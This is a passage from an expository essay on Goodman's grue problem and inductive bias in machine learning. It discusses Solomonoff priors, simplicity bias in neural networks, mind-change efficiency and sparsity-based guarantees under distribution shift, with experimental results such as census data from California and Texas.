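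### Were the data really ambiguous?

If copied statements can affect which rule a model learns, the training data may never have been truly ambiguous. The questions fit both rules, but the language as a whole may favour one. For example, the same kinds of phrase appear in different positions, and verbs agree with distant subjects. A hierarchical grammar can describe these patterns more compactly. McCoy and colleagues found evidence for this objection in 2018. When they added subject-verb agreement to their artificial language, all six model designs became more likely to move the main auxiliary.

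Ahuja and colleagues made the objection precise by comparing grammars. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a grammar given the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that it would generate those data. Their prior favours grammars with fewer symbols and rules. They used a simple agreement task in which every training sentence fitted both the hierarchical rule (agree with the subject) and the linear one (agree with the most recent noun). They then scored four grammars on a set of 120 sentence types and a set of 12. The scores are logarithms, and those closer to zero are better:

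| Grammar | Simplicity (log prior), 120 types | Fit (log likelihood), 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| A list of the sentence types | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Any category of word may follow any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

The hierarchical grammar has the best total for the varied data, and transformers trained on such sentences chose the hierarchical verb nearly every time. The crude grammar in the last row has the best total for the less varied data, and transformers trained on it chose the hierarchical verb only about half the time.

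The match is suggestive, but it rests on two datasets and on grammars that the researchers wrote by hand. When an algorithm simplified those grammars, the hierarchical grammar's lead over the linear one on the varied data shrank from 229 to 67. On the less varied data, a two-layer transformer followed the linear rule, while those with more than four layers showed no bias toward either rule. The grammars' scores were the same regardless of depth, so they can't explain this difference.

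The objection is right that data can fit two rules for questions and still favour one grammar for the whole language. But evidence from other sentences bears on questions only if both follow the same kind of rule, which a learner has to assume. McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks would apply evidence from one task to another by training them on questions and tense changes together, with one task ambiguous and the other clearly hierarchical. The clear tense task hardly affected the ambiguous questions. Clear questions did lead to the hierarchical rule for tense in one version, but the researchers attribute this to the question data, which already contained examples of the agreement that the tense task required. Indirect evidence therefore reduces the need for a bias towards hierarchical rules only if the learner has another bias, towards treating the whole language uniformly.

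*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) describes a more natural test that uses real text. In each of four languages, the test has two training sets of equal length made from Wikipedia. One set includes sentences that support hierarchical rules and the other excludes them, so any difference between the resulting models should come from that evidence.

### Rules and resemblance

More evidence for the intended rule can make a network less likely to follow it. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) gives an example with invented words. A learner sees a green diamond called a "dax" and a purple diamond called a "fep", then has to name a green circle. Both colour and overall resemblance favour "dax". If the learner also sees a purple circle called a "fep", a learner looking for a rule should still say "dax", since feps now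 come in both shapes and only colour separates the labels. A learner that goes by resemblance has no clear answer, because the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep.

Dasgupta and colleagues ran the same test on film reviews, with positive or negative sentiment as the label and the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. Networks whose training reviews never contained "film" correctly labelled 84 per cent of test reviews that did, all of which had the same sentiment. When the training data also included reviews of the opposite sentiment that contained "film", accuracy fell to 30 per cent, even though every added label was correct. Similarly, removing all the blond women from the training data of a network that classified faces by sex raised its accuracy on blond men from 60 to 75 per cent.

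Extending a category by resemblance, as the network does, can work in one domain and fail in another. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that rules work well when new combinations of features behave systematically, but that a learner that applies one rule everywhere will overgeneralize in a domain with many rare exceptions.

### The same data from another language

The same is true of the rules for questions. A language could be exactly like English except that its speakers always move the first auxiliary to form a question. Its statements and ambiguous questions would be the same as those of English, so it would produce an identical training set. A network that learned from this set to move the main auxiliary would be right about English and wrong about the other language.

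Like the work on the word-matching BERTs, these experiments can show which rule a network projects and what influences the outcome, but not whether that rule was projectible.

The grammatical rules of human languages typically depend on phrase structure, so a linguist has good reason to find the imaginary language far-fetched and to expect the hierarchical rule in a newly discovered one. But that inference requires knowledge of other languages, and these networks had been trained on only a fragment of one.

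## Simplicity as the criterion

A learner with no other languages to consult needs some general reason to prefer one rule over another when both fit the data. The most common suggestion is Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits. "All emeralds are grue" seems to fail this test because it includes a time *t* that is not needed to fit the evidence.

Goodman replied that simplicity depends on the language. By the symmetry argument, people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" need an extra clause about *t* to state the green hypothesis, just as English speakers need one to state the grue hypothesis.

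Scorzato shows that this problem extends to any theory, however complicated. If the symbol Ξ stands for a quantity that is zero exactly when all the theory's laws hold, the whole theory becomes Ξ = 0, a single short hypothesis. Counting the kinds of thing a theory postulates doesn't help either, since one new word can cover all of them.

### Description length

Programming languages seem to offer a measure of simplicity that depends less on the choice of language, because any general-purpose one can imitate any other. The **description length** of a string of bits, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints it on a given universal computer, which is one that can run any other computer's programs once it has an interpreter for them. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives an example in Python. A program that prints zeros forever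 takes two lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones also needs a counter. If 0 means a green emerald and 1 a blue one, the first program corresponds to "all green" and the second to "all grue", with *t* falling after the tenth emerald.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, who was strongly influenced by Carnap's work on induction, turned this idea into a method of prediction. Suppose that someone feeds a universal computer random bits by flipping a coin. The **Solomonoff prior** of a string *x* is the probability that the output begins with *x*:

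*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*))

The sum runs over the minimal programs *p* that make the computer print a string that begins with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of *p* in bits. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so short programs count for much more than long ones. Dividing *M*(*x*1) by *M*(*x*) gives the probability that the next bit after *x* is 1.

This method comes with a guarantee, which Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* by treating the prior as a weighted mixture of many predictors. The loss on each bit is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. If a rival predictor has weight *w* in the mixture, the mixture's total loss never exceeds the rival's by more than log₂(1/*w*). For a weight of 1/1,024, that is 10 bits for any sequence, however long.

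But the guarantee supports Occam's razor less than it might seem to. The same proof works for any positive weights, including weights that favour complicated predictors, so it gives no reason to weight simple predictors more heavily.

No computer can run the method either, because calculating *M* requires a general way to tell whether a program will ever print anything more, and no program can do this. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that this flaw can't be fixed, because no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence that the predictor never learns, by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2.

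### A grue computer

The description length of a string depends on the computer. The **invariance theorem** limits how much. For any two universal computers *U* and *V*, there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

|*K*_U(*x*) − *K*_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*

where *K* is the description length on each computer. The proof is short. Any program for *V* will run on *U* if an interpreter for *V* comes first, and the same holds the other way round, so *c* is the length of the longer interpreter. It does not depend on *x*.

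A fixed constant sounds harmless, but it can exceed the whole difference between "green" and "grue". Neth points out that a "gruesome" universal computer would rank the grue sequence as the simpler one, and it is easy to design such a machine. Let *U* be an ordinary computer. Let *V* run exactly the same programs as *U*, but flip every bit of output after the thousandth. *V* is still universal, because a programmer can cancel the flip by writing a program that flips those bits once more. The shortest program for any sequence on *V* is the shortest program for the flipped sequence on *U*. Suppose that the lengths on *U* are 20 and 40 bits:

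| Sequence | Hypothesis | Shortest program on *U* | Shortest program on *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros for ever | All emeralds are green | 20 bits | 40 bits |
| A thousand zeros, then ones | All emeralds are grue | 40 bits | 20 bits |

The program lengths are invented, but they are exactly swapped between *U* and *V*. Counting only these programs, the odds are 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, for green on *U* and for grue on *V*. A thousand green emeralds leave both sets of odds unchanged, since both hypotheses predicted every one of them. For the next emerald, *V* gives blue the same probability that *U* gives green. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, which only requires *c* to be at least 20. Ebtekar and colleagues cite Leike and Hutter's more general 2015 result that universal priors can distribute their probability arbitrarily over the sequences of any given finite length.

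Defenders of Solomonoff's method usually answer that the choice of language stops mattering in the long run. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) states that more data will override any difference between two languages after finitely many steps. In the example, the thousand-and-first emerald refutes either the green hypothesis or the grue one on both computers. Occam's razor is then no longer needed to choose between them, but Goodman asked what to expect before *t*. *Law without law* (2017), which applies Solomonoff's prior to the foundations of physics, discusses a grue-like test on bits and also finds only an asymptotic answer.

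Neth adds that anyone making actual predictions can't rely on this answer. The convergence theorem applies to the true Solomonoff priors, which nobody can compute, and computable approximations do not always converge. So either the choice of language can make a permanent difference, or the method can't guide anyone's predictions.

The choice of vocabulary can decide between a hypothesis and a variant that reverses it after *t*, even when it adds little to the length of a description. A grue-speaker can define "green" once and reuse the definition, so switching vocabulary adds only a fixed number of bits. Computational complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, suggests treating this overhead as minor, because as learning problems get larger it becomes a negligible part of the total and hardly changes the number of examples a learner needs.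 But if a hypothesis takes a million bits to state and reversing it after *t* takes another 20, the odds still favor the original hypothesis by about a million to one. On a computer that takes grue as basic, those odds favor the reversed hypothesis instead.

### Starting from the information one has

Ebtekar and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They note that any probability distribution counts as a preference for simplicity in some language, namely one that gives short codes to whatever the distribution makes likely. A preference for simplicity therefore rules out no distribution unless the language is specified.

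They propose to measure simplicity from an **information vantage point**, meaning all the information a learner already has. Their example is the text of *Hamlet*. Someone can specify it by writing it out in full, sending a compressed file to a reader who has the right software, or sending a one-line download command to a reader with an internet connection. For a reader who knows the play by heart, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. The more information the reader starts with, the shorter the description can be.

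Formally, they give the universal computer access to a store of background information, *q*, and define the Solomonoff prior *M*^q using programs that can look things up there. Write *L* for a predictor's total loss on the data *x*. Their main theorem then holds for every rival predictor *p*:

*L*(*M*^q, *x*) − *L*(*p*, *x*) ≤ *I*^q(*p* : *x*) + constant

Here *I*^q(*p* : *x*) is the number of bits of information about *x* that the rival's code contains and *q* does not. They also prove that no short program can create such information, so a rival can do much better only if someone has built part of the answer into it.

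This gives them a reason to dismiss the cubic that agreed with the identity function at 4, 8 and 11. A learner could easily have picked the identity function after the first example. It could not have picked out that cubic until it had seen all three, because specifying the cubic takes as much information as the examples contain. "Grue" is harder to dismiss in this way, since Goodman needed only a date to define it.

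For people today, "grue" would need a longer description, because our books, instruments and software all use "green". Relying on this background is better than choosing a language arbitrarily, because nobody chooses the information they start with, and in practice it may be the best advice available. But a community whose records were all in terms of grue and bleen would have a different *q*, and the theorem would then support expecting blue emeralds just as strongly.

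We are also still free to choose the computer. If we take the computer with the store and flip every bit of its output after the thousandth, we get another universal computer with the same store, and the theorem holds for it with a different constant. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that if a learner has access to a more suitable computer, *q* will contain an interpreter for it, and a short address is enough to find it. This makes the constant smaller, but the odds still favor grue, by eight to one if the address is three bits long.

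The guarantee also concerns the total loss, not the next prediction. A learner who is a million to one in favour of green and then sees a blue emerald loses about 20 bits, once. That loss is trivial over a long sequence, but the guarantee does not help someone who depends on the first prediction after *t*. Ebtekar and colleagues say they cannot be sure that the method will predict accurately, only that no realistic alternative is substantially better. The method moves Goodman's question from why we should use "green" to why our information favours it.

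### Languages tied to measurement

Scorzato tries to constrain language by what people can measure. Anyone can rewrite a theory as Ξ = 0, but doing so does not produce an instrument that measures Ξ. Scorzato assumes that a single direct measurement always gives a central value with an unbroken range of error around it. A thermometer can read "20 ± 1 degrees", for example, but not "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1".

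Suppose someone measures the colour of a newly found emerald very close to time *t*, using a colorimeter and a clock that are both slightly imprecise. The result is a single region in terms of green and blue, a narrow band of green wavelengths at about time *t*. It splits into two regions in terms of grue and bleen, because the emerald is grue if the true time was just before *t* and bleen if it was just after. On Scorzato's assumption, grue can therefore be measured only indirectly.

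Scorzato then defines the **epistemic complexity** of a theory as the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent formulation. Two formulations are equivalent only if they agree logically and predict the same measurements with the same precision. Under this definition, Ξ = 0 does not count as a mere rewording of a theory. The grue theory is also longer in any language, because it needs an extra step to get from what people measure to "grue".

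One objection is that somebody could build a grue detector. Scorzato replies that a colorimeter wired to a clock still measures colour and time. A detector that reported one wide range near *t* would be less precise than the ordinary instruments. A direct and precise detector would need new physical laws and a new observable quantity, and the theory would have to list these in addition to the old ones.

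This breaks the symmetry, because people can change their words at will but not their instruments. However, all our evidence about instruments comes from before *t*. If we assume that colorimeters will keep responding to wavelength in the same way, we are projecting one more ordinary predicate over its grue-like rivals. Scorzato would not regard this as a failure, since the aim is to identify the assumptions scientists act on, not to prove that those assumptions will lead to true predictions. The account is plausible as a description of why scientists ignore "grue".

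For an image classifier, pixel values are the closest thing to direct measurements. Defined in terms of pixels, "cat or dog" is almost certainly simpler than its XOR rival, which needs an extra step. But choosing the simpler rule could also mean choosing a shortcut, as with the classifier that relied on frowning, because "grass" may well be simpler than "cow".

### Changing one's mind as little as possible

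Formal learning theory compares methods by how efficiently they reach the truth, rather than starting from simplicity. Schulte (2005) applies this approach to emeralds in *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*. Let "grue(*n*)" be the hypothesis that the first *n* emeralds are green and all later ones are blue. Assume that either all emeralds are green or grue(*n*) is true for some *n*, and that a method must eventually settle on the true hypothesis.

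The natural method conjectures "all green" until a blue emerald turns up, then switches to the matching grue hypothesis. Compare a method that conjectures grue(3) after the first green emerald, switches to "all green" if the fourth is also green, and switches again if a blue one appears later:

| What the emeralds turn out to be | Changes of mind, natural method | Changes of mind, grue(3) method |
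|---|---|---|
| All green | 0 | 1 |
| Three green, then all blue | 1 | 0 |
| Nine green, then all blue | 1 | 2 |

The natural method changes its conjecture at most once, but the other may have to change it twice. A method that always predicts that the next emerald will be blue does worse still, because if all emeralds are green it never settles on the truth. Schulte proves that any reliable method that changes its conjecture at most once must respond to a run of green emeralds by conjecturing "all green" or by making no conjecture yet.

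This argument does not depend on vocabulary. Grue-speakers would describe the hypotheses differently but count the same number of changes. The argument also does not assume that green is more likely than grue.

The preference for "all green" depends on the list of possibilities, as Schulte acknowledges. If the only candidates are "all green" and Goodman's single grue hypothesis with a fixed *t*, either is a good first conjecture, because neither can lead to more than one change of mind. A different list reverses the preference. Suppose emeralds are either all grue, with *t* fixed after the thousandth, or grue up to some point and bleen from then on. This list includes "all green", the case where the switch to bleen happens exactly at *t*. It has the same structure as Schulte's list with the words exchanged, so a method that minimizes changes of mind must now project "grue" from green emeralds.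 Schulte's result improves on comparing the lengths of sentences, but someone still has to decide which sequences are possible.

The result is even less useful for a classifier that stops learning after training. The natural method is efficient because it corrects itself as soon as it sees a blue emerald, but a fixed classifier can no longer correct itself.

### What random networks compute

Whatever philosophers make of simplicity, neural networks seem to be biased toward simple functions. In 2019 Valle-Pérez and colleagues set the weights of an untrained network at random and examined which function resulted. A network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output has 128 possible input combinations and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If all of them were equally likely, nobody would expect to see the same one twice.

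*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) recounts that the probabilities of different functions vary by orders of magnitude, and that the evidence supports a roughly exponential fall in probability as complexity increases. One measure of complexity was how well a function's list of answers compresses, using a method related to the one in zip files. Far more settings of the weights produce a given simple function than a given complicated one, so if training picks more or less at random among the settings that fit the data, it will usually return a simple function.

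In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), Mingard and colleagues compare this bias with Solomonoff's prior. The resemblance suggests a connection, but a network does not compute description lengths. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers use compression measures because they are concrete, though simplicity could be defined in other ways.

The bias also depends on the network's design. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work by Teney and colleagues, who changed the formula that each unit applies to its inputs and obtained networks that favour complex functions instead. We could even build a grue network by adding a fixed last step that reverses the answer whenever the top-left pixel is yellow. With random weights, this network would compute "cat or dog, XOR pixel colour" exactly as often as the ordinary network computes "cat or dog".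 Engineers would have to add that step deliberately, which is a good explanation of why real networks do not behave like this, but does not justify the way they do behave.

### When the simplest feature is the wrong one

A preference for simple functions can also be too strong. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues trained networks on points with several coordinates, more than one of which was enough to separate the two classes. The simplest coordinate required only one threshold. A harder one required two, because its values formed three slabs, with one class in the middle and the other on both sides. The networks relied on the simplest coordinate and ignored the harder one. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that they did so even when the simplest coordinate separated the classes by a smaller margin, which made the resulting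 rule more fragile.

This result is several years old and came from deliberately extreme data. The Waterbirds networks, which had first trained on other photographs, still learned to recognize birds, though they also relied on the background. But Shah and colleagues identified a general risk, and later work has found it in newer designs. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) studied rules that depend on whether an odd number of certain inputs are 1. Transformers were so strongly biased toward simpler functions that the researchers could construct noisy datasets from which the transformers failed to learn the right rule.

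Whether simplicity bias helps depends on the task. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports earlier experiments in which a stronger bias improved accuracy on image tasks, but argues that researchers should distinguish its effects on different kinds of image task.

Experiments support the claim that many common network designs favour simple functions. Whether we should trust the predictions of simple functions more is a separate question. A popular argument connects the two by reasoning that, because networks favour simple functions and generalize well on real problems, those problems must be simple in the same sense. Goldblum and colleagues made an argument of this kind in 2024. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by asking what the complexity is relative to, and their objection to choosing a bias by its track record also applies here.

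The argument is still good evidence by ordinary scientific standards, and engineers have good reason to use it. But it supports a bias that has suited past tasks on average, so it helps little when the simplest rule that fits a particular dataset is to look at the grass.

### Correct answers and consistent errors

Simplicity might favour truth over falsehood, because true answers follow from one set of rules while errors can take any form. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training language models from scratch on mathematics problems with contradictory solutions. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. The errors were random in one version, while in another a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

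The usual test checks whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. But it is biased when errors can take many forms. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would give half the probability to the correct solution and divide the other half among the errors, so the correct solution would always be more probable than any single error. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced. On this measure, such a model gives the correct solution exactly 50 per cent of the total probability.

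In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59.0 per cent with random errors and 48.8 per cent with the consistent false rule, or 49.3 per cent when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Smaller models showed no preference for correct answers on this data, though they also gave some probability to solutions that had never occurred.

Krestnikov first attributed the difference to description length. A model can store a consistent false rule compactly, but it has to memorize random errors one by one. To test this, Krestnikov used false rules that added a number from a fixed table to the correct product. If description length were responsible, longer tables should have helped the correct answers. In the 86-million-parameter model, tables with 1, 4, 16 and 64 entries gave shares of 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 per cent. Krestnikov withdrew the explanation,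 although the paper's title still reflects it.

What did make a difference was whether the model could predict which error would appear. In a further experiment with a 474-million-parameter model, Krestnikov changed only how the training data selected the wrong answer, apart from the consistent rule, which had its own single wrong answer:

| How the training data chose the wrong answer | Correct solution's share |
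|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By one consistent false rule | 49.9% |
| From a ten-entry table, using one visible digit | 43.4% |

Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Despite the last figure, the model still preferred the correct answer to the false one, giving it 65.1 per cent when only those two were compared. The low share may partly reflect weaker arithmetic. The one-entry table is also an exception to the main finding, because it was a single consistent rule and the correct answers still had an advantage over it. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

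Some of these data contradict others, whereas Goodman's emeralds fit both hypotheses, so the experiment is not a case of "grue". But it still gives reason to doubt that a preference for regular patterns will lead a model to the truth. A false rule can be as regular as a true one, and then the balance of the data matters more. The model preferred the false rule in 72 per cent of comparisons when 60 per cent of the solutions followed it, and in 90 per cent when 80 per cent did.

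## Dependence on few features as the criterion

Since the length of a description depends on the language, Aaronson and colleagues count something else, namely the features of the input that a hypothesis uses. In their example of the emeralds and sapphires, every stone has two features. One is the time *t*, and the other is "emeraldness" *e*, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. A hypothesis *f*(*t*, *e*) outputs 1 for green and 0 for blue. The two candidates are:

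- green: *f*(*t*, *e*) = *e* at all times
- grue: *f*(*t*, *e*) = *e* before time *T*, and 1 − *e* from then on

Both fit any training examples from before *T*. Aaronson and colleagues prefer the first because it depends on one feature, while the second depends on two.

A hypothesis about inputs with *n* features is ***k*-sparse** if it depends on at most *k* of them, so that changing the others never changes its prediction. The green hypothesis is 1-sparse and the grue hypothesis is not. Preferring sparse hypotheses is a form of Occam's razor for which there is a theorem about what happens when the distribution shifts.

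### The theorem

Let *f* be the true function and *h* any function that fits the training examples, both *k*-sparse. Let *A* be the set of features that *f* or *h* uses, which has at most 2*k* members. The theorem concerns test distributions that match the training distribution on the features in *A* and may differ in any way on the rest. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such *h* has an error of at most ε on every test distribution that matches in this way, provided that the number of training examples is at least

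*C* × (*d* + *k* log *n*)/ε × log(1/δε)

Here *C* is a constant, and *d* is the VC dimension of the functions the learner allows once the *k* features are fixed. The term *k* log *n* arises because the learner doesn't know in advance which features matter.

Searching through many more features requires relatively few extra examples. The theorem leaves *C* unspecified, but if all features are yes-or-no, the simpler bound for finite sets of functions gives definite numbers. If five features matter, about 5,700 examples are enough to keep the error to at most 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence when there are a thousand features to search, and about 9,100 when there are a million. Without sparsity, the same calculation gives 73 million examples for a learner that allows every function of just 20 features, though only about a million different inputs exist.

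The first of the proof's two steps uses classical learning theory. The *k*-sparse functions form at most *n*^*k* classes, one for each choice of features. Aaronson and colleagues show that merging *M* classes of VC dimension *d* gives a class with a VC dimension of at most 4*d* + 10 ln *M*, so merging these classes gives at most 4*d* + 10*k* ln *n*. With enough examples, any function in the merged class that fits them has an error of at most ε on the training distribution.

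The second step extends this to the test distribution. Whether *h* and *f* disagree about an input depends only on that input's features in *A*, so how often they disagree depends only on the joint distribution of those features. If that distribution is the same in testing as in training, *h* is wrong equally often in both.

The features that the hypothesis uses must keep their distribution, not only those of the true function. In the red-pixel example, the XOR rival also uses the pixel, so it can go from always right to always wrong while the mix of cats and dogs stays the same. The grue hypothesis has the same defect, because its *A* contains the time as well as emeraldness, and the time has changed, so there is no guarantee. For green, *A* contains only emeraldness, so the guarantee still holds at later times as long as the mix of stones stays the same.

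The guarantee also depends on the features' joint distribution. If equal numbers of cows on grass and camels on sand swap places, the proportions of animals and ground types stay the same, but their joint distribution changes. A network that learned to label by the ground then loses its guarantee. Sparsity could not have prevented this mistake, because "label it by the animal" and "label it by the ground" each use one feature.

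An approximate match is enough for a weaker result. If no sizeable group of inputs, defined by the features in *A*, is more than three times as common in testing as in training, the learner needs roughly three times as many examples. But if a sizeable group in testing never occurred in training, no number of examples is enough, which is why the theorem has to set some features aside as irrelevant.

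### The older bounds

Computer scientists had already worked on learning in one setting, or "domain", for use in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used by somebody else. For any function *h* in a class *H*, they prove that

test error of *h* ≤ training error of *h* + *D* + λ

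*D* is the largest difference, over all pairs of functions in *H*, between how often the two functions disagree in one domain and how often they disagree in the other. λ is the smallest total of training error and test error that a single function in *H* can achieve. The bound is useful because a developer can estimate *D* from unlabelled data, such as the new user's unsorted email.

The bound is useless for Goodman's problem, though. "Green" and "grue" never disagree before *T* and always disagree afterwards, so *D* is 1 and the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 100 per cent. Aaronson and colleagues make the same objection about the single pixel that changes colour. Restricting *H* to one-feature functions does not help, since "it is after *T*" is itself a one-feature function, and it agrees with "always 0" throughout training but disagrees with it throughout testing. The sparsity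 theorem avoids this problem because it depends only on the learned function and the true one, however much other pairs disagree in testing.

We could also make *D* zero by leaving only the green hypothesis in *H*. Then λ is 0 if later emeralds are green and 1 if they are blue, so finding λ means answering our original question. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that λ cannot be estimated. The sparsity theorem has a similar gap, because we can't check that the two distributions match on *A* without knowing which features the true function uses.

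### Mixed features and imperfect rules

Real data may have no single feature that represents emeraldness. The first layer of a neural network typically combines its inputs into weighted sums, and a function that depends on only one input may depend on all of the sums. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to **subspace juntas**, functions of the form *f*(*x*) = *g*(*Wx*), where *W* turns *n* features into *k* weighted sums and *g* uses only those sums. The proof is the same, except that training and testing must now match on the sums that *f* and *h* use.

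This generality makes the bound much larger. In the bound they derive for a broad family of functions *g*, the term *k* log *n* becomes *kn*. With a million features and *k* = 5, that term grows from 69 to about five million. If *g* can be any function, there may be no finite bound. They give the example of a single square wave, which alternates between 0 and 1. It has a VC dimension of 0 by itself, but applying it to every possible weighted sum produces a class with infinite VC dimension.

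The extension also lets "grue" back in. Suppose that time runs from day 0 to day 100, that *T* is day 60, and that *s* = *t* + 100*e*. The grue hypothesis then says that a stone is green exactly when *s* is at least 60 and below 160:

| Stone | Day | *s* | Green hypothesis | Grue hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerald | 10 | 110 | Green | Green |
| Sapphire | 10 | 10 | Blue | Blue |
| Emerald | 80 | 180 | Green | Blue |
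| Sapphire | 80 | 80 | Blue | Green |

So both hypotheses depend on a single weighted sum. The theorem still gives no guarantee for grue after day 60, because the distribution of *s* changes. But counting dimensions does not favor green over grue. A learner could prefer green because it needs one cutoff and grue needs two, but that is the familiar preference for simple rules, which again raises the question of who chose the language.

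A further theorem covers cases where no function in the class is perfect. The test error of the best-fitting *k*-sparse function is then at most (opt + λ)/*r* + ε, where opt is the lowest training error in the class, λ is defined as before, and *r* measures how well the two distributions match on *A*, with 1 being a perfect match. If opt is 2 per cent, λ is 5 per cent and *r* is 1, the test error is at most 7 per cent plus ε. The number of examples needed now grows with 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many.

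### From California to Texas

Aaronson and colleagues tried the idea on US census survey data from 2024. They trained models on 81,451 Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on 58,797 Texans. The data had 711 columns, and only 287 of them came from the ten features normally used for this task. The model was a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the columns, with a penalty on large weights that sets many of them to exactly zero. Weakening the penalty lets in more columns:

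| Columns used (average of five runs) | Accuracy, held-out Californians | Accuracy, Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

As the number of columns increases from 102, the held-out score hardly changes, but accuracy in Texas falls by more than nine points. The denser models also used columns whose distributions differed more between the two states, as the theory predicts.

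The number of columns can't be the whole explanation. Accuracy fell only 1.4 points as the number rose from 102 to 604, but 8.1 points over the next hundred or so. At two of the weakest penalties the models used 701 and 702 columns, yet accuracy in Texas was 79.0 per cent at one and 77.3 at the other. A weaker penalty also permits larger weights, which may account for much of the drop. Aaronson and colleagues call the result an association and point out that they measured shifts one column at a time, whereas the theorem concerns the joint distribution.

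Other evidence goes against using few features. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models that used every available feature with models restricted to features that causally influence the outcome, across 16 prediction tasks on tabular data. The unrestricted models were more accurate on every task, in both the original domain and the new one. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the relation between several causal features and the outcome had shifted, while the unrestricted models gained from non-causal features that stayed stable.

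If that reply is right, it fits the theorem better than the slogan "use few features". The theorem requires the features in *A* to keep their joint distribution. A hypothesis with fewer features has fewer that could shift, but a model with fifty stable features is still safer than one with a single feature that is about to change.

### Are networks sparse?

An image classifier receives pixels, and a cat's ear can be in any corner of a photo, so the correct function from pixels to "cat or dog" probably uses nearly all of them, including the top-left one. Its XOR rival does too, so the two functions are equally sparse. Since the top-left pixel is now in *A*, the theorem gives no guarantee for either function once that pixel's colour changes. The example works only if "cat or dog" is already a single feature.

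Researchers have established a different bias for some networks, toward polynomials of low degree. If we write yes-or-no features as +1 and −1, every function of them is a polynomial, and the XOR of two features is their product, which has degree 2. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) studied when learners trained on only part of the possible inputs settle on the lowest-degree polynomial that fits. A learner that does so would choose "cat or dog" over its rival. But a low degree does not mean few features, since the sum of a thousand features has degree 1 and the product of three has degree 3.

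Even this bias depends on how people encode the data, so a choice that engineers may regard as formatting can change what a model projects. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, considered features with more than two values. A simple kind of network learned the lowest-degree function when the values were represented as evenly spaced points on a circle, but that network and transformers sometimes did not when the values were represented as ordinary integers.

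Sparsity seems to matter in language. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in LLMs* proves that an idealized transformer can handle texts longer than those in its training if each word-piece depends on a small, fixed number of earlier ones. This result concerns the sparsity of the task and does not establish that a trained network ignores everything irrelevant.

Finding the relevant features is also much harder than the sample sizes suggest. A million features contain about 8 × 10²⁷ sets of five, far too many to try one by one. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, proves that no general shortcut exists once the number of relevant features grows even slowly with the total, assuming that a problem underlying much of modern cryptography is as hard as cryptographers believe. The result concerns the worst case, so real data may be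 easier. But it means that 9,100 examples can contain enough information to identify a sparse rule that no learner could find in a reasonable time.

### Where the features come from

Aaronson and colleagues explicitly assume that the world reaches us "not as an amorphous mass, but via distinguished features", such as separate channels for sight and hearing. But by the symmetry argument, a learner could just as well receive "emerald XOR late" in place of *e*, where "late" means from *T* on. The grue hypothesis would then be the one that depends on a single feature. The theorem would still hold for this learner, but a preference for sparse hypotheses would select grue.

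Fixing the input features is not enough either, because the result also depends on what the labels mean. If the features are still *t* and *e*, but the person who labels the stones writes 1 for "grue" and 0 for "bleen", every emerald examined before *T* still gets a 1 and every sapphire a 0. The 1-sparse hypothesis *f* = *e* fits these labels, but it now means that emeralds are always grue, so it predicts that those first examined after *T* will be blue. A hypothesis that predicts green ones would need both features.

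Scorzato's argument from measurement works less well here. A reply modeled on it would be that no ordinary instrument records "emerald XOR late", but "emerald" and "cat" are not sensory channels either. A person or an earlier stage of learning had to construct them from light and sound. A learner that constructs "cat" when the compound of cat and pixel would fit equally well has already made the choice that Goodman wanted explained.

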